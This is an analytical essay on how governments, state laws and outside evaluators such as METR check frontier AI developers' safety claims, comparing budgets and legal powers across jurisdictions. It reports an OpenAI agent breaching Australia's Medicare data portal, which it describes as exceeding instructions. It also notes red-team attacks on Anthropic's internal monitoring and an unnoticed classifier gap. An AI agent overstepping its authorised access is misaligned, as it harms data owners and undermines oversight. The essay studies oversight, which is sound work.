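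Japan has made its requirements part of government purchasing. Under its 2026 guideline on generative AI, agencies are to have systems tested before release and checked again after a major model update. These requirements bind only companies that sell to the government, but Japanese guidance can carry more weight than its legal status suggests. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A table of formal powers may therefore understate what Japan's government can get from a domestic firm. It is less clear whether an American developer would respond the same way.

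Singapore publishes test methods that companies can choose to use. Its AI Verify framework lists specific technical attacks, which few government toolkits do, and in 2026 it added a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Schwab and colleagues found only one firm commitment there, the government's promise to test frontier models itself.

Canada has a voluntary code of conduct that major frontier developers have not signed. Its National Research Council recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models, which adds to the government's capacity but places no duty on any company. An expert on Canadian policy did not expect a general AI law and attributed this to the government's focus on helping firms commercialise AI. In that account, the lack of powers is due more to political choice than to a shortage of money.

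### How twenty jurisdictions check claims about AI

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample includes the UK, the EU, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the US or China. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026, and recorded every provision on testing an AI system or checking claims about it.

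They found 136 such provisions in 16 of the jurisdictions. Ninety (66 per cent) provide for self-assessment, and 30 (22 per cent) allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some provisions offer a choice, so a company covered by one of the 30 may still be free to assess itself.

Most of the 90 provisions are not laws that let frontier developers evaluate their own models. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The other 130 are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. Schwab and colleagues counted 43 provisions that place the duty to evaluate on organisations that use AI, such as banks and public agencies, and 40 that place it on providers.

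The counts also depend on how governments draft their documents. Each section normally counts once, so a guide with many sections counts for more than a short statute. New South Wales alone produced 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. The 66 per cent describes what governments have written down, not how often anyone relies on a self-assessment.

Most of the provisions that name a type of test don't specify the score a system has to reach or what counts as failure. An official who receives a self-assessment under such a rule has no agreed basis for rejecting it, and many officials never receive one. Among the separate provisions on systemic risk, fewer than a quarter require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. A government that doesn't receive the results is leaving the matter to the developer more than relying on its reports.

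#### Where independent checks come from

Independent checks were most common in finance and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. In Dubai's international financial centre, the data protection commissioner used an existing power to accredit certification bodies and built the most explicit system of third-party AI certification in the sample.

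This pattern suggests that legal authority explains the use of independent checks better than funding does. Governments added these checks where a regulator already had authority over the companies, which their new AI institutes mostly lack. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of authority, because funding may differ too. Financial supervisors often have experienced staff and secure income from fees on the firms they oversee.

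Schwab and colleagues could not test whether underfunding pushes oversight toward reliance on developer self-reports, because they recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill. They warned against generalising from their sample, which they chose for variety rather than at random. They also built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

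A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It scored 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to the end of August. Most were better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The conference said its sample should not serve as a ranking. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which develop AI models.

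Both surveys suggest that governments create AI institutes more readily than they make the institutes' tests mandatory. An institute is fairly cheap and few companies object to it, but mandatory testing requires legislation and invites opposition. In Chile, a bill that includes mandatory evaluations has been before the legislature since 2024, and academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings.

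### Money set against powers

Sorting the seven governments by both measures leaves gaps where a test of the underfunding claim would need evidence.

| Known annual budget | Specific legal powers over frontier developers | Access mainly by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50 million | — | UK |
| Below $50 million | — | US, Canada |
| Blank | EU, South Korea | Japan, Singapore |

The US is an imperfect fit for its place in this comparison because, although CAISI depends on agreements with developers, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The other six governments have less leverage of this kind because the leading American developers are outside their jurisdiction. They can restrict what a company sells in their own markets, which gives the EU more leverage than Singapore.

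The UK has the most funding and the strongest record of public testing, as we would expect if underfunding were the main cause of reliance on self-reports. It built that record without any power to compel developers, which suggests that a government can test models before it has a law. If weak legal powers were the main cause, the EU should rely on self-reports least, because its powers are the strongest. Yet its system starts with the developer's own assessment. EU law makes self-reports compulsory and easier to challenge, but does not replace them.

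UK AISI can produce its own evidence but needs developers' permission to access their models. The AI Office can demand access, but until it has more testers it will often have to use developers' evidence. In this comparison, funding and legal powers seem to complement each other more than they substitute for each other, since an evaluator that is strong in only one still depends on developers.

Seven cases cannot show how much funding or legal powers matter. The countries also differ in when they set up their evaluators, whether they host developers, how close they are to American intelligence agencies and how much their governments favour regulation. There are more plausible explanations than governments with known budgets. The cases are also not independent, because the evaluators want access to mostly the same models, and one decision by the US government or a San Francisco developer can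 affect several of them at once.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has the same difficulty. It compares six cases of AI governance, from sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. Oversight looked weaker where the systems were more capable, but those cases also tended to have weaker institutions, and Rost could not tell which of the two explained the weaker oversight. He concluded that six cases support "pattern identification, not causal inference".

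A few cases can disprove a general claim, even though they can't establish what usually happens. The UK's 30 tests show that a government can do substantial testing without legal powers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a prior UK test, which shows that a leading budget does not guarantee access.

Changes within one jurisdiction would provide better evidence than comparisons between countries, and two are under way. UK AISI is due to receive much more money while its legal position stays the same. If it then tests more models or examines each one for longer, and developers are no more willing to share models than before, the money probably explains the increase. If developers withhold more models, the extra funds may go into research or into tests of models already on sale. The EU got its legal powers first and is due to have testing capacity by 2027. EU officials could publish how often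 they accept a developer's report without testing the model themselves, both before and after the new testers start work.

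## Who tests AI models now, and what outside checks have found

When a government evaluator does not test a model, the developer may test it under a voluntary promise, or a law may require the developer to publish its results. Governments and developers can also bring in outside testers. All of these arrangements existed by late 2026, and some outsiders had found faults in developers' reports. Those faults help show what a larger public testing budget would have changed.

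### Voluntary promises came before the evaluators

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, share information about risks, and publish what their models could and could not do. The UK did not announce its AI safety institute until late October, and the US followed in early November. The UK had already promised £100 million to a taskforce that later became UK AISI, but in July the taskforce was still recruiting.

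The White House relied on company promises in 2023, before CAISI existed, so CAISI's small budget cannot have been the reason. The government may still have had little choice but to ask for promises, because it had no testers. But in October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The US institute was not yet running, so the US could compel self-reports before it could test anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 as a burden on innovation, a reason that had little to do with CAISI's budget.

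On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company agreed to set up internal controls and to partner with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

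None of those steps gives a task to CAISI or any other government evaluator. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear when the companies signed.

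Lack of money is a more plausible cause of the accord than of the 2023 commitments, because by 2026 CAISI existed and was short of funds. But Trump gave other reasons. On the day of the signing, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", and he described a race with China that only one side could win. Given those views, he would probably have preferred self-policing whatever CAISI's budget. His administration had also asked Congress to more than double that budget, so it does not seem to have meant the accord as a cheap replacement for public tests.

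The value of the accord will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. If developers do both, their auditors will have much the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors who reported false readings.

### What California and New York make developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it will assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

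| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

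Neither law requires a government test or an independent audit. A developer can comply with SB 53 without using outside assessors, as long as it discloses that none took part. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were, not to what enforcement would cost the state.

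SB 53 also lets the developer write the framework that it has to follow. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by strength, from those that allow an action to those that require one. They concluded that the framework requested evaluations of a few risks, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but required none. OpenAI's chief executive could reject the safety group's advice and also co-led the board committee that oversaw those decisions.

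Coggins and colleagues studied only the text of OpenAI's policy, and the company may have behaved better than the text required. Almost any company policy would fail their test, because they counted a provision as a demand only if the company could not work around it. SB 53 partly meets their objection, because a large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, but a developer that wrote itself a permissive framework can still do what it permits.

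California's attorney general can sue a developer for making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but needs evidence that the statement is false. The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, does not run tests that would provide this evidence, so it would have to come from an outside evaluator or an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

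The fines are also small, so under the simple audit model, a bigger state testing budget would do little to make developers more honest until legislators also raised the penalties. But the deterrent is larger than one fine, because a developer may commit several violations at once and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity.

New York could soon provide better evidence of how budgets affect oversight. Its new office will assess developers and publish annual reports, but the law sets these duties before anyone knows how many specialists the office will employ. If the office ends up with a handful of generalists who summarise what developers send them, even though legislators wanted real scrutiny, that would be a fairly clear case of underfunding leading to reliance on self-reports.

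### Contractors for the European Commission

A government evaluator that lacks its own testers can hire outside contractors. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety, mainly to support the AI Office in enforcing the AI Act. Five of the six lots covered kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents.

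Even if the Commission spent the whole sum in one year, it would equal about an eighth of UK AISI's 2025/26 budget. Still, the tender shows that a public body short of testers can buy independent work for fairly little money instead of relying on the developer, as long as it has access to the models and has staff who can judge the results. METR lists technical assistance to the AI Office among its partnerships, though that work may not be under this tender.

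Short contracts may be a poor way to build lasting capacity. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. All ran on grants, free computing credits or other resources that expired. Some did high-quality work, but none documented the dedicated computing, permanent team and multi-year mandate that Adan and colleagues considered necessary for monitoring models as developers update them. They concluded that project funding suits individual evaluations but poorly suits a standing evaluator.

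Their evidence is at most suggestive for the EU. They had no comparison group of permanently funded evaluators, and a contractor for the Commission works for a public body that will still exist when the contract ends. But if the expertise stays with the contractors, the AI Office may have to buy it again for each new round of models.

Adan and colleagues also distinguished control over a test from the money spent on it. In their cases, evaluators who designed a test but depended on others to run it never reached more than partial independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, reached a high level of independence with about 20 hours of computing on a grant it controlled. They acknowledged that the link between control and independence is partly true by definition, because they counted the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

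The work was divided in a similar way in three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya contributed translations and analysis, but there is no record of either running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so poverty does not fully explain the pattern. It is unclear from the documents whether Canada chose its role.

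### The non-profit inside Anthropic

METR, the American non-profit whose employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, has since gained wider access to the company. It relies on donations and does not charge for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, and UK AISI, a publicly funded body, is among its funders, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026).

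In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the September accord as background and names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as additional evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported embedding evaluators, but OpenAI had not announced a plan of its own by mid-October.

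Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Other METR projects that autumn had different terms.

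| Published in 2026 | Subject | METR's evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1, before release | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Could review and edit |
| 20 October | Misalignment chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact |
| 5 November | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public |
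| 9 November | Mythos 5.2, before release | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. They called their work relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's report to go on.

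Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, the best-funded government evaluator, but it did give METR access for ten working days. Anthropic's decision, not any evaluator's budget, determined who saw the model early. METR's check could not fully replace one by UK AISI because it covered only the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An outside evaluation can therefore still consist largely of a critical review of the developer's own reports.

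METR's check of Mythos 5.2 had similar limits. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results, based partly on its own test and partly on information from Anthropic. For a broader view, it referred readers to its 5 November assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had placed the best existing assessments of AI developers at the lowest of their four assurance levels. To reach the next level, assessors must see more non-public information, rely less on company statements and examine the whole company instead of a single model. METR's November assessment seems to have gone part of the way towards that level.

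Critics doubt that METR can restrain a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, that some of them are too close socially to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed the social ties, and its later criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties did not stop it from speaking out. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, could presumably send them away.

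### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. Both had a chapter on automated research, which covers the danger that AI will speed up the development of AI or other technologies beyond what people can manage.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed this chapter of the February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

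The August report had a different fault. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

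METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but objected to how the company had supported or presented it.

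The public version was an understatement, mainly because it left out how unsure Anthropic was. It is hard to call it a lie, since a central estimate just below two is consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2". A prosecutor would struggle to prove such a statement false under SB 53, but the omission could matter a great deal to an official deciding whether a warning threshold had been crossed.

METR's own estimate was uncertain too. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable versions of the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

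Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

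Anthropic's reason is serious, since the concern is that AI development may be moving too fast. But the public now has to trust the developer somewhat less and METR more. That is an improvement if METR is independent and competent, but readers cannot directly verify either from a redacted report.

### A breach that Australia learned about three months later

Testing cannot replace timely reports of problems that arise after a developer starts using a model. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

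More money for a government evaluator would probably not have shortened the delay. A good test might have shown beforehand that the agent tended to exceed its instructions, and OpenAI might then have restrained it. But once the breach had happened, the information was in the records of OpenAI and the Australian portal, so Australia needed someone to tell it or its own security staff to notice.

The new US state laws might not have helped either. SB 53 covers incidents that involve death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a break-in with minor effects may not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have reported to California, and the law does not require California to warn a foreign government. A useful rule would cover smaller incidents and require the developer to inform the victim.

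A reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident or should have discovered it. If OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done, a 72-hour deadline would have removed only part of the delay. In that case, governments would also need to require developers to keep and review records of what their agents do.

### Where more public money would have helped

A lack of public money does not explain why outsiders took until November to find the understatement in Anthropic's August report. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for each CAISI employee, that comes to roughly $185,000, or just over 1 per cent of CAISI's 2026 resources. The estimate leaves out the free tokens and the years METR had spent building its expertise, but CAISI could have afforded even several times as much.

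METR's findings depended on the private report, internal data and conversations with Anthropic's researchers, not on extra testing. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Unlike the EU AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI had no power to demand the private report, and more funding would not have changed that.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can also request an outside review of the company's risk report, at no cost to governments. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

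Because the published reports are redacted, governments need people who can read the full versions more than they need people to test models. Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A few officials with the right expertise and secure computers could then judge whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion. They also recommended a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that inspects the accountants of listed companies. It would set standards with the government's approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would take some public effort, most importantly a law, but far less money than testing every model.

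*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, and Anthropic disclosed it in its August report, having not noticed it earlier. A larger budget for outside testing would have had the best chance of exposing the gap sooner. A reporting duty would not have helped during those months, because Anthropic did not yet know about the problem.

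A government evaluator might have found the gap sooner by regularly attacking the released product. It would not have needed special access if the gap affected ordinary customer accounts. It would have needed enough staff to keep testing the same safeguards every month instead of moving on to the next new model. It could still have missed the gap, since Anthropic has more specialists and data than any public body and still took eleven months to find it.
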